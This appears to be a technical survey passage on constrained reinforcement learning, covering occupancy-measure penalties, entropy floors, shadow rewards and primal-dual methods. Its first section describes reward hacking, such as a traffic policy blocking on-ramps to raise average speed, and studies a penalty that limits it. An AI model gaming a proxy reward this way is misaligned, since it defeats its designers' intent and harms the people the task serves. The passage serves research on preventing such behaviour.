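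### Limiting reward hacking

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use closeness to a reference to counter reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the reward its designers wrote down (the proxy) but badly on what they wanted. The paper requires the proxy to have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the state-action pairs that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, a few autonomous cars regulate the flow among human drivers. The proxy is average speed and the true objective is short commutes. A policy trained on the proxy blocks the on-ramps, so that cars on the highway move freely while cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

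Their main theorem bounds the damage in terms of the χ² divergence, and it has a short derivation. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, and call them T (true) and P (proxy). Then

P = rT + √(1−r²) · Z,

where Z also has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with T. Now take averages over the state-action pairs of a new policy π. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of Z is at most √χ²(q_π‖q_base). Rearranging gives

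E_π[T] ≥ (1/r) · ( E_π[P] − √((1−r²) · χ²(q_π‖q_base)) ).

The left side is the gain in true reward over the base policy, in standard deviations. Suppose r = 0.8 and the proxy rises by one standard deviation. With χ² = 1.5, the true reward rises by at least 0.33 standard deviations. With χ² = 4, the bound is −0.25, so it no longer rules out a loss.

Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward rather than imposing a hard limit on χ². Their theorem sets the multiplier at √(1−r²) times the proxy's standard deviation. Listing q is infeasible for a large environment, so they train a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the new policy's state-action pairs from the base policy's. Its output estimates the ratio q_π/q_base, from which they compute the penalty for each step. The algorithm alternates between training the discriminator and improving the policy.

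The usual alternative penalises differences between the two policies' action probabilities in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty of this kind can give a similar lower bound, because a small change in behaviour at one state can lead to very different states later. In an insulin dosing simulation, for example, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step drives glucose far outside the healthy range.

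The table compares the penalties in five environments by median true reward over five random seeds. Rewards for traffic and glucose are in thousands. In the language-model environment, a larger reward model stands in for the true reward.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
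| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Action χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| State χ² | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| State-action χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

The state-action penalty beats both action penalties in all four environments where they differ. It closes about 85% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward in the traffic and glucose simulations, but only 11% in the pandemic simulation. In traffic, the state-only penalty barely improves on the base policy and does much worse than the action penalties. For the language model, action and occupancy penalties are the same because the experiment treats a whole response as a single action.

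These figures are somewhat favourable to every penalty because Laidlaw and colleagues report each one at the weight that scored best on the true reward, which a designer would not have. However, they find that the occupancy penalties work over a wider range of weights, so a poorly chosen weight should do less harm. They also criticise hard constraints, which in their view move the difficulty from designing a reward to designing constraints. This criticism applies less to a distance constraint, which requires only a reference policy and a limit. But if the reference policy seldom visits good states, the constraint also keeps the new policy away from them.

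### Predictability and fairness

Ying and colleagues set a minimum for an agent's squared action counts, which makes the allowed set non-convex, as the previous section showed. The gradient is still bounded, because each entry is twice an action count and so at most 20 when γ = 0.9.

However, the formula is a questionable measure of predictability. It adds up the use of each action over all states, so the score is high when an agent uses one action most of the time. "Stay put" is deterministic, but its discounted count for each action is five, so it scores 50, the same as tossing a coin at every step, and a threshold of 80 would reject both.

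A better measure is the entropy of the action given the state, which is zero for every deterministic policy. But any constraint that allows all deterministic policies and excludes some random one has a non-convex allowed set, whatever formula it uses. This is because deterministic policies correspond to the corners of the polytope, and a convex set that contains every corner contains the whole polytope.

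Fairness requirements can be written as convex constraints. The local constraints of Ying and colleagues can guarantee each agent a minimum expected reward. Comparing agents requires a constraint that depends on more than one agent's local occupancy measure. For example, a cap on the difference between two agents' expected rewards amounts to two linear constraints. Proportional fairness, the last row of the first table, penalises an agent's losses more heavily the less reward it has. All these conditions concern expected rewards, so they don't guarantee fairness within a single run. If the random starting state decides which of two radio transmitters keeps the channel for the whole run, the two can have equal expected rewards even though in each run one of them sends nothing.

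### Constraints on a whole population

*Safe Model-Based Multi-Agent Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning* (Jusup, Pásztor and colleagues, 2023) constrains how a large population is distributed across states. It assumes infinitely many identical agents that share one policy, with μₜ giving the fraction of agents in each state at time t. The constraint is h(μₜ) ≥ C at every step, where h may be the entropy of μₜ or the negative of its distance from a distribution set by, for example, a regulator.

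A constraint at every step is stricter than one on the discounted average. Suppose a whole fleet starts in state 1 of the running example and switches state at every step. The vehicles are always in the same state as each other, so the entropy of μₜ is zero. The discounted distribution d is still almost even, so an entropy floor on d would allow this behaviour.

The SAFE-M³-UCRL algorithm also aims to satisfy the constraint during learning, while the agents' transition dynamics are still unknown. It fits a model of the transitions with error bars and bounds how far the true μₜ may lie from the predicted one. It requires the prediction to satisfy the constraint with a margin large enough to cover this distance, and the margin shrinks as data accumulate. A logarithmic barrier in the objective keeps the policy within the tightened constraint by falling to minus infinity at its edge. The guarantee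 holds with high probability, provided that the error bars are valid and the initial distribution is safe.

Jusup and colleagues tested the method on repositioning idle ride-hailing vehicles, in a simulation based on trips recorded in Shenzhen in 2016. An episode covers three evening peak hours in twelve steps. The reward measures how closely the distribution of vehicles matches passenger demand, and an entropy floor requires service to reach quieter districts, which Jusup and colleagues regard as a form of fairness. They set the floor at 85% of the maximum entropy, while the demand distribution has 67%. After 80 episodes, the learned policy performed about as well as one trained with known transitions, and it met the floor at every step. A policy trained without the constraint matched demand well but broke the floor, and it sent fewer vehicles to residential areas in the northwest and northeast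 than the constrained policy did.

The simulation lets vehicles move freely in a square without roads, and the main results assume an infinite fleet. This assumption removes a problem that smaller systems face, because independent differences between vehicles average out in a large fleet. Thousands of vehicles that start in random districts and stay there cover the city in every run, whereas a single patrol robot that does the same in a building leaves most of it unwatched.

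### An average over runs

The occupancy measure is an expectation over runs. Let d̂ be the state distribution of one run, meaning the discounted share of that run spent in each state. Then d is the average of d̂, and an entropy floor constrains H(E[d̂]). Since entropy is concave, Jensen's inequality gives

E[H(d̂)] ≤ H(E[d̂]) = H(d).

The entropy of the occupancy measure d is only an upper bound on the average entropy of a run. Expected cumulative cost is linear in d, so the cost computed from d equals the average cost of a run.

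The gap is widest for "stay put", which passes any entropy floor that some policy can meet although no run leaves its starting state. Pooling the visits from several runs narrows the gap:

| Runs pooled | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected entropy under "stay put" | 0 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

An entropy floor therefore suits a robot that gathers data over many restarts much better than one that makes a single long patrol. Wolf and colleagues mention finite-trial formulations, which evaluate a limited number of runs, as a separate line of research.

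No choice of g can distinguish between policies with the same λ, even when their typical runs differ. In the example from the first section, one agent stays in its current state with probability 0.95 at each step, and the other tosses a single coin at the start to pick one of the two "always" policies. The score 4·d̂(0)·d̂(1) is 1 for a run that divides its time evenly between the two states and 0 for a run spent in one state. The first agent averages 0.50 on this score and the second 0.18. Memory can therefore affect a score that depends on the whole run.

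With several agents, the designer must also decide which agents' visits to pool. If two robots start in different rooms and stay there, the team covers both rooms in every run, but each robot's own distribution over rooms within a run has zero entropy.

### Variance and tail risk

The same two agents show that λ does not determine the spread of the total reward. Each earns 5 on average for time in state 1. The total has a variance of 12.5 for the agent that stays with probability 0.95. The agent that tosses a coin at the start earns 0, 1, 9 or 10 with equal probability, which gives a variance of 20.5. A cap of 15 on the variance would allow the first agent and exclude the second, even though they have the same λ, so the cap cannot be written as a constraint on λ.

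This argument compares an agent with memory to one without. For stationary policies, λ determines the policy in every state the agent reaches. Together with the transition probabilities, it therefore determines the whole distribution of the total. Even then, a designer cannot write the variance as a function of λ alone, because it also depends on the order in which the agent visits states. A standard remedy is to add the reward earned so far and the current discount weight to the state. The distribution of the total is then a function of the occupancy measure of the enlarged process, which has many more states.

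Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, avoid the extra state by measuring a different risk. Optimised certainty equivalents are a family of risk measures that includes conditional value at risk, the average of the worst fraction β of outcomes. Earlier work usually applied such measures to the total reward of a run. Lee and colleagues apply them to the reward of a single step, drawn from the state-action probabilities q:

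max over t of E_q[ t − (1/β) · max(0, t − r(s,a)) ].

For a fixed number t, the expression in brackets is an ordinary reward function, so standard algorithms can optimise the policy. The learner then adjusts t as well. This measure is a function of λ, but the set of occupancy measures that meet a floor on it need not be convex. For example, with β = 0.5 and a floor of 1, a policy that always earns 1 per step scores exactly 1 and passes. A policy that earns 0 on 20% of steps and 4 on the rest scores 2.4 and also passes. An equal mixture of their occupancy measures scores 0.8 and fails.

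Lee and colleagues describe the result as robustness at each stage, which suits a machine that must avoid bad moments whenever they occur. It does not prevent runs with a low total reward. In the running example, "stay put" and "switch every step" have the same distribution of single-step rewards, so they have the same risk for every β. But "stay put" earns a total of either 0 or 10, while "switch every step" earns either 4.7 or 5.3.

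### Requirements at every state

Some hazards call for a rule that no run may break, such as a robot never entering a certain room. Qin and colleagues note that a density constraint can express such a rule by setting the density of every unsafe state to zero. Averaging over runs does not weaken the rule, because visits cannot be negative, so an average of zero means that the agent avoids the state with probability one.

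Any positive allowance weakens this protection, especially late in a run. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the designer allows 0.01 discounted visits to an unsafe state. A policy that enters the state at step 66 and never leaves makes 10 × 0.9⁶⁶ ≈ 0.0096 discounted visits, so it satisfies the limit even though every run ends in the unsafe state.

A limit of zero on the occupancy of unsafe states also conflicts with the full-support condition that keeps the entropy gradient bounded. If the initial distribution ρ gives every state positive probability, then every unsafe state has d(s) ≥ (1−γ)ρ(s) > 0 under any policy, so no policy can satisfy the limit.

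Other methods control individual actions. Jusup and colleagues describe shielding, which replaces an action only if it would lead to an unsafe state, and control barrier functions, which project an unsafe policy onto a safe set. Such methods need to know in advance which actions are dangerous. According to Jusup and colleagues, a central shield also scales poorly to many agents, and one divided among the agents monitors only part of the states or actions.

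A rule for individual states also cannot require coverage. Neither state in the running example is dangerous in itself, and whether the agent should move depends on where it has already been. A patrol robot may therefore need both a shield for the forbidden rooms and an entropy floor for the permitted ones. If the designer computes the entropy over the permitted rooms only, meeting the floor never requires the robot to be in a forbidden one.

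## Policy gradients for nonlinear utilities: the shadow reward

A learner that must keep its entropy above a floor must determine which changes to its policy raise the entropy. The policy gradient theorem shows how to change a policy to increase a cumulative reward. A nonlinear utility such as entropy has no fixed reward to use in the theorem, but the utility's gradient at the current policy can serve as the reward until the policy changes.

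### Where the theorem needs a fixed reward

Suppose that parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, determine the policy. The *Q-function* Q(s,a) is the expected discounted reward of an agent that starts in state s, takes action a and then follows the policy. The policy gradient theorem states that

∇V(r) = 1/(1−γ) · E[ ∇ln π(a|s) · Q(s,a) ],

where ∇ is the derivative with respect to θ, and the expectation draws s from d and a from the policy. The vector ∇ln π(a|s) points in the direction that makes action a more likely in state s, so the formula shifts probability towards actions with high long-run value. An agent can estimate the right-hand side from its own runs, without knowing the transition probabilities.

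The proof differentiates the recursion

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · (expected value of the next state).

If r does not depend on θ, its derivative is zero, and the derivative of Q is γ times the expected derivative of the next state's value. Expanding each next state's value in the same way leaves only the effects of changed action probabilities, which make up the theorem's formula. If r depended on θ, an extra term ∇r would appear at every step.

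### The chain rule

For a differentiable utility f, the chain rule gives

∇f(λ) = Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ ∂f/∂λ(s,a) · ∇λ(s,a).

A cumulative reward with fixed r has the gradient

∇V(r) = Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ r(s,a) · ∇λ(s,a).

The two sums are equal if r(s,a) is the current value of ∂f/∂λ(s,a). Therefore

∇f(λ) = ∇V(r), with r = ∇_λ f(λ) held fixed during differentiation.

This r is the *shadow reward*, and the Q-function computed from it is the *shadow Q-function*. Ying and colleagues take both terms from *MARL with General Utilities via Decentralized Shadow Reward Actor-Critic* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021). In the networked problem, each agent has one shadow reward for its objective fᵢ and another for its constraint gᵢ.

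The formula also saves computation. The full table of derivatives ∇λ has an entry for every combination of state-action pair and parameter, which is far too many to estimate. Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2021) observe in *On the Convergence and Sample Efficiency of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient Method* that the policy gradient theorem gives the product of this table with r directly from sampled runs.

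The shadow reward r has to stay fixed during differentiation. For example, if f is the sum of the squared entries of λ, then r = 2λ and its cumulative value is 2f, so letting r vary would double the gradient.

### The shadow reward in the two-state example

At d(1) = 0.8, where p ≈ 0.83, the entropy's derivative −ln d(s) − 1 gives a shadow reward of 0.609 in state 0, which the agent visits less often, and −0.777 in state 1. The derivative with respect to λ is a tenth as large, because d is 0.1 times the visit counts. The figures below use the scale of d.

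The cumulative shadow reward has the same gradient as the entropy but a different value. Here it is 0.2 × 0.609 − 0.8 × 0.777 = −0.50, while the entropy is +0.50.

Each action leads to the state of the same number, and the agent behaves alike from then on. Hence Q(s,1) − Q(s,0) is 0.9 × (−0.777 − 0.609) ≈ −1.25 in both states. This is also the derivative of the entropy with respect to p, so the learner should lower p to raise the entropy. The shadow reward then changes:

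| p | d(1) | Shadow reward, state 0 | Shadow reward, state 1 | Q(s,1) − Q(s,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.609 | −0.777 | −1.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.139 | −0.614 | −0.68 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.307 | −0.307 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.32 | −0.614 | 0.139 | 0.68 |

With the ordinary reward of 1 in state 1, the last column would be 0.9 in every row, so all its variation comes from the changing reward. If the learner jumps from p = 0.83 to p = 0.30, its old Q-values are still higher for action 0, although action 1 is now better.

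A learner that fully optimised the first row's reward would always choose action 0. The linear approximation predicts an entropy of 1.54 for that policy, more than twice the possible maximum, but the true value is 0.20. Milosevic and Scherf therefore recommend small updates, which keep the problem approximately linear from one update to the next. They point out that widely used algorithms such as PPO and TRPO already limit how far each update moves the policy, so they can handle a nonlinear utility if the reward is recomputed at each iteration. This argument concerns the form of the update, and Milosevic and Scherf do not derive a convergence rate from it.

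### Estimating the gradient from runs

The learner does not know λ, so it has to estimate the shadow reward as well as the Q-function. One iteration has five steps:

1. Run the current policy B times for H steps each.
2. For each state-action pair, add γᵗ for every visit at time t, and divide the total by B. The result is an estimate λ̂.
3. Compute the estimated shadow reward r̂ = ∇_λ f(λ̂).
4. Fit a *critic*, a parametrised estimate of the Q-function, to the discounted sums of r̂ along the runs.
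5. Sum γᵗ Q(s,a) ∇ln π(a|s) over each run, average over the runs, and move θ in that direction.

The simpler REINFORCE method skips the critic and uses the observed sums of r̂ directly. Stopping after H steps misses a fraction γᴴ of the discounted visits, which is about 0.5% for γ = 0.9 and H = 50.

If the learner uses the same runs to estimate r̂ and the gradient, the two errors are correlated. The variance-reduced method of Zhang and colleagues avoids this in most iterations by using the previous iteration's shadow reward, which is only slightly out of date because successive policies are close together.

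### Bias in the estimated utility

Even if λ̂ is correct on average, a nonlinear function of it generally is not. Suppose the learner takes ten independent draws from the state distribution at d(1) = 0.8 and computes the entropy of the observed frequencies. The average result is 0.443, although the true entropy is 0.500. By Jensen's inequality, the estimate is too low on average, as it was for the entropy of single runs. A second-order expansion shows that the bias is about (K−1)/(2n) for K states and a large number n of draws. Averaging the entropies of many small batches does not remove this bias, so the learner should pool the counts before computing the entropy.

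The direction of the estimation bias matters for a safety constraint. If g is concave, the average of g(λ̂) is at most g(λ), so an entropy floor based on estimates is cautious on average. But the squared action counts that Ying and colleagues constrain are overestimated on average. The "stay put" policy has a true score of 50, while any single run repeats one action throughout and scores 100. If the minimum score is 80, a learner that uses one run per batch will always wrongly accept this policy. With B runs, the average score is 50 + 50/B, so larger batches quickly reduce the error.

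The entropy's shadow reward is sensitive to noise because it becomes infinite for any state that a batch misses. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* smooths the entropy by adding a constant τ to each probability. With τ = 0.01, no entry of the shadow reward exceeds 3.6 in size, but an entry can still change 100 times as fast as the estimated probability. A smaller τ tracks the true entropy more closely but amplifies estimation errors more.

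Counting becomes impractical in large state spaces. Twenty yes-or-no variables give about a million states, and reducing the entropy bias to 0.01 would take about fifty million draws by the formula above. In a continuous space, λ is no longer a finite list of numbers, and Barakat, Fatkhullin and He (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, note that the derivative in the chain rule needs further mathematics to be well defined.

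### Single-agent algorithms

Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, tried to avoid estimating λ. For a concave utility,

f(λ) = min over z of [ ⟨z, λ⟩ − f*(z) ],

where f* is the concave counterpart of the Fenchel conjugate. For any candidate reward z, ⟨z, λ⟩ is an ordinary cumulative reward V(z), which the learner can average over runs. The gradient is the vector x that maximises, in the limit of small δ,

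min over z of [ V(z) + δ⟨∇V(z), x⟩ − f*(z) ] − (δ/2)‖x‖².

To first order in δ, the minimum over z is f(λ) + δ⟨∇f, x⟩, the utility after a parameter step δx. Subtracting the quadratic term puts the maximum over x at x = ∇f.

The gradient estimate's error falls as 1/√n with n episodes. But on a fixed batch, V(z) is ⟨z, λ̂⟩, so an exact solution gives the same gradient as counting visits and differentiating f, and the method needs as much data even though it computes the gradient differently.

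The 2020 paper's lasting contribution is its convergence result. A utility that is concave in the occupancy measure λ can be non-concave in the policy parameters θ, so gradient ascent might stop at a poor policy. But if the policy class covers a convex set of occupancy measures, and small changes in λ correspond to small changes in θ, the learner can always improve a suboptimal policy by moving λ slightly towards the optimum. With exact gradients, the gap to the best policy then shrinks as 1/t after t updates, or exponentially if the utility is strongly concave.

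A later variance-reduced method, TSIVR-PG, needs fewer samples. It estimates λ and the gradient from a large batch at the start of each epoch, then corrects both estimates with small batches. Each correction compares the new policy with the previous one on the same runs, reweighted by the ratio of the runs' probabilities under the two policies. If the policies' action probabilities differ by 10% at each of 50 steps, this ratio can reach 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117, so TSIVR-PG caps the length of each update to keep the ratio bounded.

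In a test on an 8-by-8 grid, the gap to the optimal return shrank as a power of the number of episodes, with a fitted exponent of −0.496 compared with −0.5 in theory. The test used an ordinary reward, so it does not confirm the rate for nonlinear utilities. In a separate test with a concave exploration objective, the method outperformed an earlier entropy-maximising algorithm. Barakat and colleagues achieve the same theoretical rates with one run per iteration by giving every update a preset length.

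For large finite spaces, Barakat and colleagues approximate λ(s,a) by a weighted sum of m chosen features and fit the weights by regression. The learner then needs the shadow reward only at the state-action pairs it visits. The guarantee has an error floor that depends on the quality of the features, and it requires every state to have positive initial probability. The regression may also be hard in practice, because it estimates the occupancy of a randomly drawn pair from a single run, and in a large space this estimate will nearly always be zero.

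*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* instead restricts the environment. Its main setting has transition probabilities of the form φ(s,a)ᵀMψ(s′), with known feature vectors φ and ψ and an unknown matrix M. The probability of state s′ at the next step then depends on the current step only through the average of φ. The learner estimates M and this average, and can compute the occupancy of a single state-action pair as needed. A bonus for rarely observed transitions encourages exploration, so the initial distribution need not cover every state. Reusing old runs reduces the number of runs needed from order ε⁻⁴ to order ε⁻². The guarantee applies to finite-horizon problems and to a policy chosen at random from all those learned.

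*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* allows for errors in the utility by treating f as a cost with an uncertain parameter ξ. The learner searches for the worst ξ in a given set, then uses the shadow reward for that ξ to improve the policy. This could help when the reference distribution in a distance constraint is only approximately right.

The stated complexities measure different quantities. In the table, Õ omits logarithmic factors, and "stationary" means that the gradient has length at most ε.

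| Source | Method | Guarantee | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Variational gradient | Gap to the optimum, exact gradients | O(1/t) after t updates |
| Zhang and colleagues | TSIVR-PG | Stationary | Õ(ε⁻³) samples |
| Zhang and colleagues | TSIVR-PG, concave utility | Gap of at most ε | Õ(ε⁻²) samples |
| Barakat and colleagues | Linear approximation of λ | Stationary, up to a floor | Õ(ε⁻⁴) samples |
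| *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* | New runs each iteration | Gap of at most ε | Õ(ε⁻⁴) runs |
| *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* | Old runs reused | Gap of at most ε, up to a policy-class error | Õ(ε⁻²) runs |
| *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* | Worst-case utility, strongly concave in ξ | Approach to a stationary point | O(1/√K) after K iterations |

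The ε⁻² result for TSIVR-PG depends on a policy class that can represent every policy and on a well-behaved local inverse from λ to θ. Barakat and colleagues use nearly the same condition, which they call strong, and leave relaxing it to future work.

### A decentralised version for teams

The decentralised shadow-reward actor-critic (DSAC) of Zhang and colleagues extended general utilities to teams of agents. Each agent has a private utility of its own local occupancy measure λᵢ, and the team maximises the average of these utilities without constraints. Every agent sees the global state and all actions, but communicates only with its neighbours on a graph.

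An agent can compute its own shadow reward from its local visit counts, but this is not enough to improve its policy. Its actions also affect where the other agents go, so its gradient depends on the average of all the agents' shadow Q-functions. In DSAC, each agent keeps a copy of a common critic, adjusts it using its own shadow reward, and averages the critic's parameters with its neighbours'. Repeated averaging spreads the information through the network, while the utilities and policies remain private.

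The critic takes only one step per iteration while the shadow reward keeps changing, so its estimates always lag behind. To control this lag, the convergence proof limits the policy's step size in proportion to the critic's. DSAC needs Õ(ε⁻²·⁵) samples with one round of averaging per iteration, or Õ(ε⁻²) with several. These counts look better than the single-agent rates because they bound the *squared* length of the gradient by ε. Bounding the length itself by ε takes Õ(ε⁻⁵) and Õ(ε⁻⁴) samples, respectively. An imperfect critic also adds an error that further training does not remove.

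Zhang and colleagues also prove convergence to the global optimum for concave utilities, given a perfect critic and a condition from the 2020 paper. That condition requires the achievable occupancy measures to form a convex set, and those of product policies generally don't. For example, suppose two agents earn 1 if both go left, 2 if both go right, and nothing otherwise. Once both go left, small independent changes to their policies only reduce their reward, so gradient ascent can stay there.

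In an exploration test with two agents, each agent estimated 100 occupancy values, while a centralised method had to estimate 10,000. DSAC performed about as well as its own centralised variants. But the objective is also different. A sum of local entropies does not reward the agents for spreading out from each other, since two agents that always move together can each cover the whole area.

In a second experiment, agents had to reach their goals while limiting a cumulative cost for crossing an unsafe region. Zhang and colleagues imposed the limit through a quadratic penalty with a fixed weight z. Such a penalty can leave the limit violated. In the two-state example with a cap of 7 visits to state 1, an agent that makes v > 7 visits would maximise v − z(v − 7)². Its best choice is v = 7 + 1/(2z), or 7.5 visits for z = 1 and 7.05 for z = 10. A larger weight reduces the violation but never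 removes it, and it makes the shadow reward change more sharply near the limit.

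## Lagrange multipliers and when they recover the constrained optimum

Instead of fixing the weight of a penalty in advance, a primal-dual method adjusts it during training. It multiplies the constraint function by a Lagrange multiplier μ ≥ 0 and adds the product to the objective, which gives the *Lagrangian*

L(λ, μ) = f(λ) + μ · g(λ).

A policy that violates g(λ) ≥ 0 pays μ for each unit of violation, and a policy with room to spare earns μ for each unit of slack. The method alternates between two updates with step sizes η₁ and η₂:

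θ ← θ + η₁ ∇_θ L(λ, μ)

μ ← max{ 0, μ − η₂ g(λ) }.

The policy update is a policy gradient step with shadow reward ∇f + μ∇g. The multiplier update increases μ while the policy violates the constraint and decreases it while the constraint has slack.

### The duality gap for one learner

Let f* be the best objective value among policies that satisfy the constraint, and let D(μ) be the maximum of L over all policies for a fixed multiplier μ ≥ 0. D(μ) is never below f*, because the constrained optimum has g ≥ 0 and so its value of L is at least f*. The *dual value* is the smallest D(μ) over all μ ≥ 0, and the duality gap is the dual value minus f*. If the gap is zero and some multiplier μ* attains the dual value, the constrained optimum maximises L at μ*.

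The duality gap can be zero even when the problem is non-concave in the policy parameters θ. If f and g are concave in the occupancy measure λ, then the Lagrangian L is also concave in λ for every nonnegative multiplier.

Concavity closes the gap by a geometric argument. For every occupancy measure, plot the point (g(λ), f(λ)) and add all points below it or to its left. The resulting region is convex, because a mixture of two occupancy measures does at least as well on both functions as the mixture of their scores. The point (0, f*) lies on the boundary, so a straight line through it has the whole region on one side. Slater's condition, that some policy has slack of at least ξ > 0, places part of the region to the right of (0, f*), and the line therefore cannot be vertical. Its slope is some finite −μ*, and

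f(λ) + μ* g(λ) ≤ f* for every λ.

Hence D(μ*) ≤ f*, and the gap is zero. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves this for a single learner with cumulative rewards. *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Ying, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proves it for convex CMDPs, in which f and g are concave, assuming that the parametrised policies can come arbitrarily close to every occupancy measure.

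The same inequality limits the size of the multiplier. Applied to a policy with occupancy measure λ̃ and slack ξ, it gives f(λ̃) + μ*ξ ≤ f*, so

μ* ≤ (f* − f(λ̃)) / ξ.

The numerator is the optimum's advantage over the cautious policy. Algorithms use this bound to confine μ to an interval, which keeps the Lagrangian's gradient bounded during training. The interval is short if the designer knows a policy that has ample slack and still performs well.

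### Solving the two-state example

Take f = d(1), the reward per step, and g = H(d) − 0.5. (With the cumulative reward 10·d(1) as the objective, every multiplier below would be ten times as large.) At a fixed price, L = d(1) + μ(H(d) − 0.5) peaks where

1 = μ · ln( d(1)/d(0) ),

unless this would require a d(1) above 0.95, the highest value any policy reaches.

| μ | Best d(1) | Its entropy | D(μ) |
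|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.950 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.813 |
| 0.721 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.813 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.948 |

The dual function D reaches its minimum of 0.80 at μ = 1/ln 4 ≈ 0.721. This equals the constrained optimum, so the duality gap is zero. If μ is too low, the policy that maximizes the Lagrangian violates the entropy floor, and if μ is too high, it gives up reward for more entropy than the floor requires. The coin-tossing policy has reward 0.5 and exceeds the entropy floor by 0.193, so the optimal multiplier is at most 0.30/0.193 ≈ 1.55. A policy with d(1) = 0.75 tightens this bound to 0.81.

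At the optimum, the entropy term contributes 0.721 × 0.609 ≈ 0.440 to the shadow reward in state 0. In state 1 it contributes −0.560, and adding the task reward of 1 also gives 0.440. Because the two states have equal shadow rewards, freezing the reward would not hold the agent at the right mixture. Recomputing it corrects drift. If d(1) rises to 0.85 with the same multiplier, the shadow reward becomes 0.65 in state 0 and 0.40 in state 1, which pushes the agent back toward the optimum.

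Slater's condition fails if the entropy floor is raised to its maximum, ln 2, because only policies with d(1) = 0.5 then satisfy the constraint, and none of them has slack. For large μ, D(μ) is approximately 0.5 + 1/(8μ), so it approaches the optimum of 0.5 but doesn't reach it at any finite μ. The duality gap is still zero, but the multiplier in a primal-dual method would grow indefinitely. Wolf and colleagues point out that linear constraints don't require slack, so a policy that satisfies them is enough.

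### Guarantees for the average of many policies

PDPG, the primal-dual algorithm of Ying and colleagues for convex CMDPs, uses the two updates above, with μ confined to an interval. A general result for problems that are non-concave in θ would guarantee only an ε-stationary point after about ε⁻⁶ iterations. Ying and colleagues improve on this by applying to the Lagrangian an argument that Zhang and colleagues used in 2020 for unconstrained problems with concave utilities.

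The multiplier changes in the meantime, so it has to move slowly. With its step size η₂ set to T^(−2/3) over T iterations, the average shortfall in reward and the average violation both shrink as T^(−1/3). If f is strongly concave, meaning its curvature never falls below some positive level, η₂ = T^(−1/2) improves the rate to T^(−1/2). Ignoring constants, an accuracy of 0.01 takes a million iterations at the slower rate and ten thousand at the faster one. These rates assume exact gradients, and the paper leaves the number of sampled runs needed to future work. In its experiment, an agent had to reach a target while keeping its occupancy measure within a fixed distance of a demonstrated policy's. Of two high-reward routes, it learned the one closer to the demonstration.

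A variant, PDPG-0, achieves zero average violation. It tightens the constraint to g(λ) ≥ δ, with δ small enough to leave some slack and large enough to offset the remaining error. Since δ shrinks at the same rate as the error, the reward converges as fast as before.

Bai and colleagues pursue the same aim in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Concave Utility Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2023). Ying and colleagues write that an earlier version of that method needs about 1/ε² samples, but that it does not extend to problems that need function approximation because it optimises the occupancy measure directly, with one entry per state-action pair.

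PDPG-0's "zero violation" guarantee applies to the sum of g over all iterations. A policy with slack can cancel one that violates the constraint, so no particular policy is guaranteed to satisfy it.

### Why the policies oscillate

With a cap of 7 discounted visits to state 1, the average can be far from the individual policies. If the agent fully optimises the weighted reward in every round, it makes 9.5 visits while μ is below 1 and 0.5 once μ exceeds 1. So μ rises by 2.5η₂ per round when it is below 1 and falls by 6.5η₂ per round when it is above 1. These changes balance when the agent makes 9.5 visits in about 72% of rounds, which gives an average of 7.

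The policies then average 7 visits and a reward of 7, which is the constrained optimum. But 72% of them exceed the cap by 2.5 visits, and the rest earn almost nothing. A smaller η₂ keeps the multiplier closer to 1 without changing either policy. Tightening the cap to 6.9, as PDPG-0 does, only lowers the share of unsafe policies to 71%.

Gradient steps turn these jumps into oscillations. The multiplier rises as long as the policy violates the constraint, so it peaks just as the violation reaches zero. The high multiplier then pushes the policy to satisfy the constraint by more than necessary, and the multiplier falls until the policy violates the constraint again. A strictly concave Lagrangian damps the oscillations because the shadow reward changes to counter any departure from the optimum, as in the entropy example.

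Damping may not be enough in practice. Wolf and colleagues ran PDPG on a grid world where the agent had to maximise the entropy of its state-action distribution, a strictly concave objective, under a linear safety constraint. The policies oscillated around the constraint even after a hyperparameter search.

One way to use the average is to compute a single policy from it. In the cap example, the averaged occupancy measure has 3 visits to state 0 and 7 to state 1. The recovery formula turns it into a policy that chooses action 1 with probability 0.12 in state 0 and 0.98 in state 1. This policy satisfies the cap exactly.

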